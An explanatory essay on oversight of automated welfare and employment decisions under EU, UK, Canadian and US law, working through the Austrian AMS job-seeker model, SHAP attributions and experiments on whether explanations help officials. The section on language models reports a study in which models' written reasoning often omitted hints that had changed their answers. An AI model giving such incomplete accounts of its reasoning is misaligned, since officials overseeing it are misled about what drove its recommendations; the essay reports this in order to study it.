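These guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. The Act originally applied the duties themselves from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for systems that control access to essential services as 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission, older systems intended for public authorities have longer, but must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments changed several neighbouring provisions but not the wording of Articles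 14 and 26.

### Passing one rule and failing the other

Suppose the invented office's model decides all 10,000 applications while a well-trained supervisor watches a dashboard. The supervisor understands the model's limits and can reverse any decision or stop the system, so this arrangement could satisfy Article 14. But if the supervisor examines 20 cases in a month, the other 9,980 decisions are still based solely on automated processing, and Article 22 prohibits them unless an exception applies.

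The reverse can happen when an office hides the model from its officials, as DWP does with advances. Britain is outside the EU, but if an office in an EU country did the same, its officials would have to judge each case on the evidence, which helps to satisfy Article 22. But they couldn't interpret or disregard an output they never saw, so they couldn't carry out oversight under Article 14. The office would have to give that job to someone else, such as the analysts who test the model, and give them the power to stop it.

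Hiding a model's score from an official may well be sensible, because it removes a number the official might defer to. But it also makes it harder for the official to notice that the model is relying on an outdated tax record. An official judging a case needs different information from a supervisor judging the model, so an office may do best to give these jobs to two people.

According to the Commission's draft, not every automated decision-making system meets the AI Act's definition of AI, so a program that applies fixed, hand-written rules may fall outside the Act. The rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment could be one example. Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to AI, because automated processing includes simple rules.

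The Commission and EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (June 2026) reported that a first draft could appear soon and the final version by the end of the year.

### Rules in Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain has kept the idea of meaningful involvement but loosened the prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law and treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data,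 such as health records.

According to the British regulator's guidance on AI, for involvement to be "meaningful", reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. DWP's employees seem to meet this standard for the requests that the model refers to them, provided they have enough time. No one reviews the requests that DWP approves automatically, so the Act's safeguards probably apply to those.

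Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases the required human involvement on a system's likely impact. Federal departments must rate that impact from level I to level IV, based partly on how long the system's effects last and how easily they can be reversed. At levels I and II, the software can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where mistakes would be hard to undo, a person must make the final decision. The Directive also covers software that only produces an assessment to assist an official, so a department can't avoid the rating by calling its model advisory. However, departments rate their own systems, which weakens the requirement.

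In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget replaced its memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21. The new memorandum sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, train the staff who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular use.

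"Principal basis" and the Court of Justice's "draws strongly" both depend on how much the decision-maker relies on the output. But heavy reliance brings a European system under a prohibition, while in an American agency it triggers a list of management duties. The memorandum is addressed to federal agencies, so it doesn't directly govern the states that are buying AI to scan SNAP applications.

### The Austrian job-seeker model

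Austria's public employment service, AMS, developed a model that estimated each job-seeker's chance of finding work and sorted people into three groups, which affected the support they could get. AMS maintained that this was not an automated decision because a caseworker had the final say. The dispute that followed is a good test of how much a caseworker's final say matters in law.

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority ordered AMS to stop using the model from the start of 2021 unless it had a proper legal basis. The authority doubted that the caseworkers' role was enough to keep the model outside Article 22. AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court ruled in its favour in December 2020. The court gave weight to the caseworkers' responsibility for the final decision and to AMS's instructions and training, which were meant to stop them from accepting the model's result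 without question.

The data protection authority took the case to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, which set that ruling aside in December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The court held that the model's calculation could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what the caseworker did, even if the caseworker formally had the final say. It sent the case back to the lower court to examine how the result influenced caseworkers.

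This ruling extends SCHUFA to an organisation that both produces a score and acts on it. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the Court of Justice was worried that an applicant might get answers from neither. AMS did both jobs, so an applicant at least knew whom to ask, but the Austrian court still applied the test of reliance. A benefits office therefore can't assume that the test won't apply because it built its model in-house.

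The two Austrian courts also looked for different kinds of evidence. Instructions and training materials can show what AMS wanted its caseworkers to do, but showing what they actually did would require records of how often they changed a jobseeker's group, how long they spent on each case and what reasons they gave.

### South Africa's social relief grant

The problem with South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is different: an official could become involved too late and with too little information. If the automated bank check rejected an applicant over money for a relative's funeral, the applicant could appeal, but the grant's regulations did not allow new evidence on appeal. An appeal official might have had the authority, skill and time to reverse the refusal, but been unable to consider what the deposit was for.

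The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour. It found several of the rules unconstitutional, including the requirement to apply online, the reliance on bank checks and government databases, and the ban on new evidence. The court based its ruling on the constitutional right to social assistance. It didn't need to decide whether the refusals were "solely" automated, because the regulations shut out eligible people either way.

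A European court applying Article 22 to the same process would first have to determine what sort of decision it was. The South African approach addresses the applicant's problem more directly, but it depends on a constitutional guarantee of access to social assistance, which many countries don't have. The government sought leave to appeal, which in South Africa normally suspends a judgment until the courts have dealt with the application.

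## How an official can see the weight of each variable

An official who wants to question a score needs to know which facts raised it, which lowered it, and by how much. This is easiest with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, because each variable has one fixed weight. The model first adds up a total:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is the value of a variable, each b is that variable's weight, and b₀ is a constant. The model then turns the total into a probability:

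p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of zero gives a probability of 50%, and higher totals give higher probabilities. If a yes-or-no variable has the weight b, a "yes" multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e^b. A weight of −0.14 therefore cuts anyone's odds by 13%. The effect in percentage points depends on the person's starting probability, because the same weight lowers 52.5% to 49.0% and 90% to 88.7%.

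### Reading the Austrian formula

In the best-known version of the job-seeker model developed for AMS, Austria's public employment service, being a woman has a weight of −0.14. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) gives the formula, which estimates the chance that a newly registered job-seeker will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months.

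Every variable in the model is a yes-or-no question that compares the person with a reference group. The group is Austrian men under 30 with only compulsory schooling and no health impairment. They work in services, live where jobs are easiest to find, and have been employed for most of the past four years without registering as unemployed. The model's constant, 0.10, corresponds to a 52% chance for this group.

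Marte-Huainigg (2020), in *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, a training presentation for AMS staff, uses the example of a 42-year-old electrical technician from Salzburg. These are the published weights that apply to him:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Constant | +0.10 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| School-leaving certificate or higher | +0.01 |
| Production job | +0.17 |
| In work for less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
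| Registered as unemployed in one of those years | +0.65 |
| At least one spell of 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Took part in a training programme | −0.21 |
| Total | −0.95 |

A total of −0.95 gives a 28% chance. The figure in the presentation is 25%, but it comes from a later version of the model and applies to someone already unemployed for at least nine months.

The list shows at a glance that the man's work history matters much more than his age or trade. But an official can still go wrong by reading one row at a time. A long spell of unemployment, which looks like the most damaging item at −0.80, always comes with at least one registration. Registering in one year adds 0.65, so the two items together lower his total by only 0.15.

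### When a negative weight brings more help

Suppose a man has a chance of exactly 66%, which is the threshold for AMS's high-prospects group. His total is 0.663. An otherwise identical woman has a total of 0.523, which gives her 62.8%, so he is in the group and she isn't. (Holl and colleagues set the threshold at "over 66%", which would exclude him too, but Marte-Huainigg's definition of the group is "at least 66%".)

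If both also care for children, her chance falls to 59.2% and his stays at 66%, because the model counts caring duties only for women. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that the president of AMS justified this on the grounds that such duties had a minimal effect on men's prospects in the data.

The weight for women caused a public controversy, but a lower score is not always a disadvantage. It depends on what each group receives, which Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, describe as follows:

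- *High prospects*: people with at least a 66% chance of three months' work in the next seven. AMS expects them to find jobs quickly, so it plans to give them little support and no wage subsidies or general training courses.
- *Medium prospects*: everyone between the two thresholds. They get the most intensive counselling and full access to training and employment programmes.
- *Low prospects*: people with less than a 25% chance of six months' work in the next two years. AMS refers them mainly to an outside service that offers counselling, workshops and help with health problems, at lower cost.

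The woman at 62.8% would therefore be offered more help than the man at 66%. At the lower threshold, a negative weight can have the opposite effect by pushing someone out of the medium group and away from most programmes. That threshold uses a separate long-term estimate, so the −0.14 can't be used to calculate how many women would lose help there. Among people with complete records, Holl and colleagues put 39% of men and 21% of women in the high range at the start of unemployment, and 3% of men and 5% of women in the low range. These gaps reflect differences in all the variables, including work history.

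Some people's groups don't depend on the weights. AMS places anyone with a job offer in the high group and anyone under 18 in the medium group. It also moves people aged 18 to 24 from the low group to the medium one.

### The formula was only an illustration

According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025), AMS later clarified that the published regression is only a representation of the procedure it actually used, which sorts people into cells by thirteen characteristics, such as age group, education and region. Each person's score is the share of past clients in the same cell who found enough work.

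This system has no single weight for sex. A man and a woman who are otherwise alike belong to different cells, and the gap between their scores can be large in one pair of cells and reversed in another. In an invented example, past records for one pair of cells show that 33 of 50 men found work (66%), as did 8 of 12 women (67%). If one fewer woman had found work, the women's figure would be 58%, and every new woman in that cell would be placed in the medium group instead of the high group.

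Many combinations of characteristics have few or no past cases. Holl and colleagues count 81,000 possible combinations before considering the length of the current spell. (Multiplying their categories gives 108,000, but counting caring duties only for women removes a quarter.) According to Marte-Huainigg, about 30,500 of the combinations contain any past cases, and about 7,700 contain more than ten. The system merges combinations with too few cases by leaving out one characteristic after another, so two clients' scores may depend on different sets of characteristics.

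The model also has 96 versions, because AMS calculates separately for two time horizons, four populations and twelve lengths of unemployment. The version for young adults gives women a *positive* weight of 0.20. Achterhold and colleagues reconstructed this version and tested it on about 200 job-seekers from a dataset of 678, all of them under 25 and registered in Vienna in 2014. It classified 67% correctly. That is a poor result, because about two-thirds of the job-seekers did not find enough work, so a rule that put nobody in the high group would have done about as well.

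Half of the people the model placed in the high group did not find enough work. Among everyone who did not find enough work, the share wrongly placed in the high group was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. Under AMS's plan, these women would have missed out on support, and the positive weight contributed to this.

The test has weaknesses besides its size. A footnote gives the weights as base-10 logarithms of odds ratios, but the logistic formula needs natural logarithms. Each weight has the right sign either way. However, if the researchers used the weights without converting them, too few people would have reached 66%, and the error rates would be wrong.

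AMS advisers would not have seen the weights. According to Marte-Huainigg's presentation, they get two percentages, the resulting group and a short text naming some striking characteristics of the client. The presentation includes a warning that these characteristics are not the cause of the grouping. About 30% of clients have no text, because the system produces it only for people with complete records. Young people, recent immigrants and people with interrupted careers are the most likely to lack it. Advisers can usually change the group and record their reasons, but they would have to do so without knowing what produced the original grouping.

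### A good prediction can support a bad policy

AMS wanted to move resources from the low group to the medium group, where it expected them to do more good. Eppel and colleagues, at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO), tested this expectation with records from 2014 to 2017. AMS was not yet using the model to allocate help in those years, so the scores could not have affected who received it.

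The researchers couldn't get AMS's own calculations, so they built a close copy of the model. They changed the two thresholds to 55% and 30%, choosing 55% to match the size and make-up of AMS's groups more closely. They then matched each person who entered a programme with up to four similar unemployed people who did not enter one that month, and compared how many had unsubsidised jobs three years later. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

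| Programme | Medium prospects | Low prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Training by outside providers | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Subsidies for courses | +5.7 | +6.5 |
| Temporary jobs in public or non-profit bodies | +4.4 | +5.6 |
| Wage subsidies (upper estimate) | +18.3 | +23.9 |

Only training by outside providers had a clearly larger effect in the medium group. Eppel and colleagues conclude that the planned shift would not bring the expected efficiency gains.

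The model predicts who will find work, but AMS needed to know whose chances would improve most with help, so even an accurate prediction can mislead. Among people in the medium group who were given temporary jobs, 43.1% were in work after three years, compared with 38.7% of similar people who did not take part. In the low group, the figures were 24.0% and 18.4%. The programme made a bigger difference in the low group (5.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4), although people in the medium group were much more likely to have a job.

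The figures for wage subsidies are less certain. The upper estimate assumes that no subsidised job would have existed without the subsidy. When the researchers compared participants with people who took unsubsidised jobs in the same month, the effect was 1.0 points in the medium group and zero in the low group. The matching could also have missed differences in motivation, and the researchers compared jobs gained, not the cost of each extra job. Even so, the results give AMS little reason to expect more from the medium group, and it could not have learned this by inspecting the weights.

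### Causes, proxies and missing facts

The Austrian formula has negative weights for past participation in AMS programmes, ranging from −0.21 for training to −0.57 for support measures. This is probably because AMS gives more help to people who already have poor prospects, so past help is a sign of difficulty. An official might conclude from the weights that the programmes harm people's chances, but Eppel and colleagues found that all four programmes they studied helped on average.

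Even more surprisingly, the largest weight in the formula, +1.98, goes to people who registered as unemployed in at least three of the past four years. It would raise the reference group's chance from 52% to 89%. These people may be seasonal workers whom hotels or building firms lay off and rehire every year. A weight describes a pattern in past records, and changing the variable may not change the outcome, so this one doesn't mean that losing more jobs would help a client.

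A variable can also stand in for something the model leaves out. AMS rates each region by comparing the number of people who become unemployed with the number who find work, and living in one of the two worst types of region lowers a person's score by 0.82 or 0.83. Allhutter and colleagues warn that the region could act as a proxy for historically disadvantaged groups, such as ethnic minorities. The list of weights would then have no entry for ethnicity, even though ethnicity affected the scores. To find such a proxy, analysts have to compare results between groups.

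Variables that usually occur together cause a different problem. Suppose the invented benefits office uses two warning signs: a gap between the applicant's declared income and their tax record, and a mismatch between the employers named in the declaration and the record. If the two signs almost always appear together, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produce nearly the same scores as 1.4 and −0.4. But an official who saw the second pair of weights might think that a mismatched employer makes an error less likely, while the first pair would suggest that it makes an error more likely.

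Finally, weights cannot correct for missing or incorrect facts. The Austrian model has no data on soft skills or motivation, and AMS expected its advisers to consider these themselves. The model also reduces every health problem to a yes or a no. Marte-Huainigg warns staff that an outdated entry, such as an old job offer, can distort the result. Likewise, an official at the benefits office could see exactly how much the income gap raised our applicant's score without knowing that she has left the job on her tax record.

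### Curves for each variable

A single weight is a crude tool for a variable such as income, where the first £50 of a discrepancy may mean nothing and the next £200 a great deal. An *explainable boosting machine* replaces each weight with a curve:

z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The training program builds the curves through thousands of small corrections, taking the variables in turn and basing each correction on one variable alone. An official can then find the applicant's income gap on the horizontal axis of a chart and read off how much it adds to the total. The model can also include a few pairs of variables, each shown as a grid instead of a curve. Amsterdam chose this type of model for its trial of software to check welfare applications.

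Curves like these can expose mistakes that accuracy figures would hide. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a closely related model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The model treated asthma as *lowering* a patient's risk, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home could have discharged some of its most vulnerable patients. Because the asthma term was visible and separate, doctors could recognise the problem and change the term.

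Models become harder to read as they gain parts. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents a model for deciding which households should receive humanitarian aid first. A person sets the weights, can veto a result and can ask for the reason behind it. The software may only build a queue for review and never rejects anyone. But the model has eight sets of weights for its seven criteria, a component that mixes these sets according to context, and a further correction. To explain one ranking, an official would need to know the mixture as well as the weights. Nowak has trained the model only on synthetic data, so it offers no evidence yet about real aid decisions.

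### Attributions for opaque models

Some models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, have no short list of weights or curves to read. For these, analysts can use an *attribution method*, which divides a finished score among the variables. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each variable's share is the average change in the score when that variable is added, taken over every possible order of adding the variables.

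Suppose the benefits office has an opaque model with only two variables, an income gap and a recent change of address. It gives these scores:

| | No recent move | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| No income gap | 10 | 20 |
| Income gap | 30 | 74 |

Our applicant has an income gap and has recently moved, so she scores 74. A reference applicant with neither scores 10, a difference of 64 points. If we add the gap first, it contributes 20 points and the move contributes 44. If we add the move first, it contributes 10 points and the gap contributes 54. Averaging the two orders gives 37 points for the gap and 27 for the move, which add up to 64.

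Correcting the tax record would lower the score by 54 points, to 20, rather than by the 37 points an official might expect from seeing "income gap: +37". Together, the two facts add 34 points more than they would separately. SHAP splits these 34 points equally between them, but correcting the tax record would remove them all. To find out what a correction would do, the official has to correct the entry and run the model again.

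The attributions also depend on the reference case, even when the applicant and the model stay the same. If the office compares her with someone who has recently moved but has no income gap, the gap accounts for all 54 points of the difference and the move for none. In practice, SHAP usually averages over a sample of other cases, so an office that records attributions should also record which sample it used. With 30 variables there are more than a billion combinations to consider, so software for many kinds of model has to approximate.

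### Language models

A large language model has billions of numerical weights, but no single weight for income. If an official asks why it recommended refusing a claim, it can write a fluent explanation, perhaps with a percentage for each factor. The model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the factors listed may not be the ones that affected the recommendation.

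In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but an office can't assume that a stated reason is complete.

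An official can test the reason that a language model's output gives for a recommendation. If the model recommended refusal and the stated reason is an income gap, the official can remove the gap from the file, leave everything else alone and ask again. The official should repeat the test several times, because the model's answers to the same question may vary.

### The Dutch childcare benefits system

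From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit applications for closer checks. The model was trained on past applications and gave new ones a risk score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no information about why an application had scored high.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. In Austria, outsiders could see the weight for women in the published formula and object to it before AMS introduced the system nationally. Dutch parents had no such formula to examine, and if Amnesty's account is right, neither did the officials who reviewed their files.

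It is harder to say how much an explanation would have helped. The tax authority demanded that many families repay their entire benefit because of small errors, under a strict reading of the law that the courts accepted for years. It also pursued families through fraud investigations that did not depend on the score. An official who saw that nationality had raised a score could have challenged the selection, but this alone would not have stopped the authority from reclaiming a year's benefit over a missing payment.

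### Explaining a score to the person it affects

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the agency had reached its result. The GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

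The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

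By this standard, the Austrian job-seeker formula would be a poor explanation, because most clients could not work out a logistic regression and because AMS did not actually apply the formula. Whether AMS's clients have this right depends on the unresolved court case over the advisers' role. However, AMS could easily produce the kind of explanation the Court suggested by looking up the neighbouring cell and telling a woman what her score would have been if she had been a man, or had finished an apprenticeship.

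SHAP figures divide up a score without showing what would change it, so they would not be enough by themselves. Our applicant would learn more if an official told her that her score would have been 20 without the income gap, well below the threshold of 70. She could then send the office the letter from her former employer. The official can tell her this only if the office lets them rerun the model with the corrected record.

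## Whether seeing the weights helps people catch errors

Showing an official the weights prevents a wrongful refusal only if the official also understands them, notices that they give the wrong result in this case, and acts on it. For our applicant, the official would have to understand that the income gap raised her score, notice that the gap comes from a job she has left, and pay her.

Some errors remain uncorrected at each step. Suppose officials at the invented benefits office understand the weights in 90% of the 600 files with wrongful flags, notice the problem in half of those, and override the flag in 80% of the cases where they notice it. Seeing the weights would then lead them to clear 216 of the 600 files. Perfect understanding would raise this to only 240, whereas noticing the problem in three-quarters of the files they understand would raise it to 324. A clearer display therefore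 helps little if officials already understand the weights but overlook what is odd about the case.

### What recent experiments found

On average, adding an explanation to AI advice improves people's performance very little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people classified cases. Among 7,706 participants who had AI advice, those who also saw an explanation did better by 0.09 standard deviations, which means a typical person with an explanation did better than about 54% of people without one. Explanations that show each variable's contribution, the kind closest to a list of weights, had an effect of 0.11. In the most reliable studies, the effect of explanations was 0.05, which could easily be chance. People who had both AI advice and an explanation did better than people with no AI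 help by 0.52, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

One reason may be that an explanation can make bad advice more convincing. Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 experienced evaluators judge entries to an innovation competition. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, some evaluators had no AI help, some saw a language model's recommendation, and others also saw its written rationale. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the explained recommendations may have led to worse decisions than the unexplained ones. But the researchers compared those decisions with the opinion of four human experts, and experts can reasonably disagree about an innovation. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* found that people failed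 to dismiss wrong advice in personnel selection and that explanations did not reduce the problem.

Professionals don't always follow a score closely enough for this to matter. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). They trained two models on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and didn't know which model had produced it.

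The "uncertainty" in the title is this disagreement between the models. Officers saw neither the disagreement nor the weights, so the experiment tests only whether the score they saw changes their decisions. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The experiment rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but with admission rates near 4%, even a one-point effect would change an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

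Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but allowed for small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off, so the officers got a weaker signal than officials would in a benefits office that refers every case above 70.

### Understanding the model but missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), an older set of experiments, tested separately whether people understood a model and whether they noticed its errors. In the experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight variables, with its weights either visible or hidden. The predictions were almost identical across versions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers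 presented the model.

Most of the 1,250 people in the first experiment were given a model that predicted apartment prices. They guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the weights of a two-variable model were the best at guessing its predictions, so seeing the weights helped them understand it. But they followed it no more closely than people with an eight-variable model whose weights were hidden followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, both groups would on average have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price.

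The model added $350,000 for each bathroom. The researchers therefore included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not, even though the bathroom weight that caused the mistake was on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

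Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who understood the model also predicted its high price correctly, and may then have anchored on that figure. Those who couldn't see the weights often assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low a price for it. This may have helped them by giving them a lower starting point.

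### Child-welfare screeners

Experienced officials might make better use of the same information. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with screeners in Colorado who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A regression model with 461 variables scored each child from 1 to 20 on how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. The researchers built a tool that used SHAP to show how much each variable had raised or lowered the score.

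Thirteen screeners used the tool in 73 case analyses and rated the list of contributions helpful in 92% of them. The tool also had a page that let them change a value and see the new score, but they rated it helpful in only 16%. That page does what our official needs to do with the tax record, but the screeners worried that people would mistake its results for advice about what would make a child safer.

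Screeners complained that the list was too long, so the researchers cut the default view to ten variables. One screener saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a score substantially, and could not imagine why that would protect a child. Visible weights should reveal oddities like this, but Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that screeners used the explanations to correct the model's errors. When screeners thought a score was wrong, they tended to disregard it altogether.

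Screeners may be right to disregard a bad score, but they can do that without an explanation. They most often said they trusted a score because it agreed with their own intuition. The 92% figure shows that screeners liked the list, but the researchers used synthetic data with no real outcomes, so they could not measure whether the tool improved decisions or helped any children.

### From noticing to acting

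Dutch police officers behaved similarly. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing, some with explanations and some without. Selten (2021), a thesis on the experiment, reports 124 participants. The officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and even a well-explained recommendation did not overturn that intuition. An official who behaved like these officers would pay our applicant if she seemed honest from the start. If the official already suspected her, an explanation of the score would probably change little.

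People do act on explanations that reveal something they object to. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants made lending decisions using an AI system's predictions of whether borrowers would default. They were more likely to override the system's recommendation when an explanation showed that it had penalised a borrower for being female or non-White. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

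This complicates a suggestion by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues to reduce distraction by hiding the weights until someone asks for them. Officials with targets for clearing files may never ask to see them.

### Asking for the official's judgment first

Another remedy is to have officials read the file and record a provisional decision before they see the score. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people price all twelve apartments before learning that a model existed. People who then saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes about as well as people who didn't see them. This fits the idea that an early judgment makes people look at the case itself. But everyone in this experiment answered first, so we can only judge the effect of answering first by comparing the results with earlier experiments, which also differed in other ways.

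The method also lets an office measure how far a model moves its officials:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

For example, an official first estimates a 20% chance of a serious error, the model's estimate is 60%, and the official settles on 30%. The official has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. An official who always adopts the model's estimate has a weight of 1. Records of these estimates would help a court decide whether officials "draw strongly" on a score.

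Making a judgment before seeing advice protects people from bad advice, but it can also make them resist good advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for medical emergencies, and participants could answer before the recommendation appeared. When the recommendation was wrong, participants who had already chosen the right answer kept it in 29 cases and switched to a wrong one in only 2. Those who waited for the recommendation were right in 6 cases and wrong in 6. But when the recommendation was right, participants kept an earlier wrong answer in 51 cases and switched to the right one in only 15. Participants chose when to answer, so the early answers may have come from easier cases or more confident people.

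### Warning about unusual inputs

The fourth apartment experiment tested a simpler remedy, a message in red saying that an apartment's combination of rooms was unusual. Half of the 800 participants saw it for two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The message helped people correct the model's price, and among those who saw it, people who could see the weights did about as well as people who couldn't.

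The researchers knew which apartments would mislead the model and put the warning only on those. A warning system in a benefits office would also produce false alarms. Suppose 50 of the office's 1,000 flagged files contain an outdated tax record, and the system puts warnings on 40 of those 50 and on 160 other files. Four out of five warnings would then be false, and officials might learn to ignore them.

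The office would also need the right kind of warning. A program that looks for rare combinations would probably not flag our applicant's file, because having a job and a salary is common. A rule that compares the date of the tax record with the date in the employer's letter could flag it, if someone has scanned the letter.

### Showing uncertainty

An office can also display how uncertain a prediction is, for example as a probability or a range of scores from several models. The admissions study shows why this might be useful, since the single score an officer saw often depended on which of two equally defensible models produced it.

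*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which showing people probabilities did not improve their overall accuracy on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI system's correct answers, corrected its wrong ones, and answered correctly overall.

| Help shown | Agreed when AI was right | Corrected AI when it was wrong | Correct overall |
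|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI system's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Judging by the figures, the system was right 60% of the time, so people who saw only its answers would have done better by copying them. A review of 74 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that displaying an AI system's confidence did not make people and AI together perform better than the better of the two alone.

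Uncertainty estimates also may not reveal that our applicant's tax record is out of date, because a model can assign low uncertainty to the score it calculates from that record.

### When explanations have helped

In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the language model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, well above the 60% they would have got by copying the AI system, but they still failed to correct more than half of its wrong answers. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Explanations may be harder to check against a benefits file, because the crucial fact may be missing from it.

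Feedback on the correct answers also seems to matter. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro's review in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, comparing each team of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they saw explanations and learned the correct answer after each case, the teams did 0.30 better, although the margin of error includes zero. Only ten studies gave such feedback and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Many officials work without such feedback, since an official who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear about the mistake unless the claimant appeals.

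Explanations can also point experts to something they can check. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the software highlighted the areas behind its prediction than when it gave the prediction alone. A radiologist can look at the highlighted area and judge whether there is a lesion, whereas an official who sees "income gap: +37" has to find another document or make a telephone call to check it.

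However, better decisions do not prove that people used the content of an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model improved their decisions, but so did highlighting words at random. A fair test of visible weights should therefore include a group that sees an equally busy but uninformative display.

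### How far the results apply to officials

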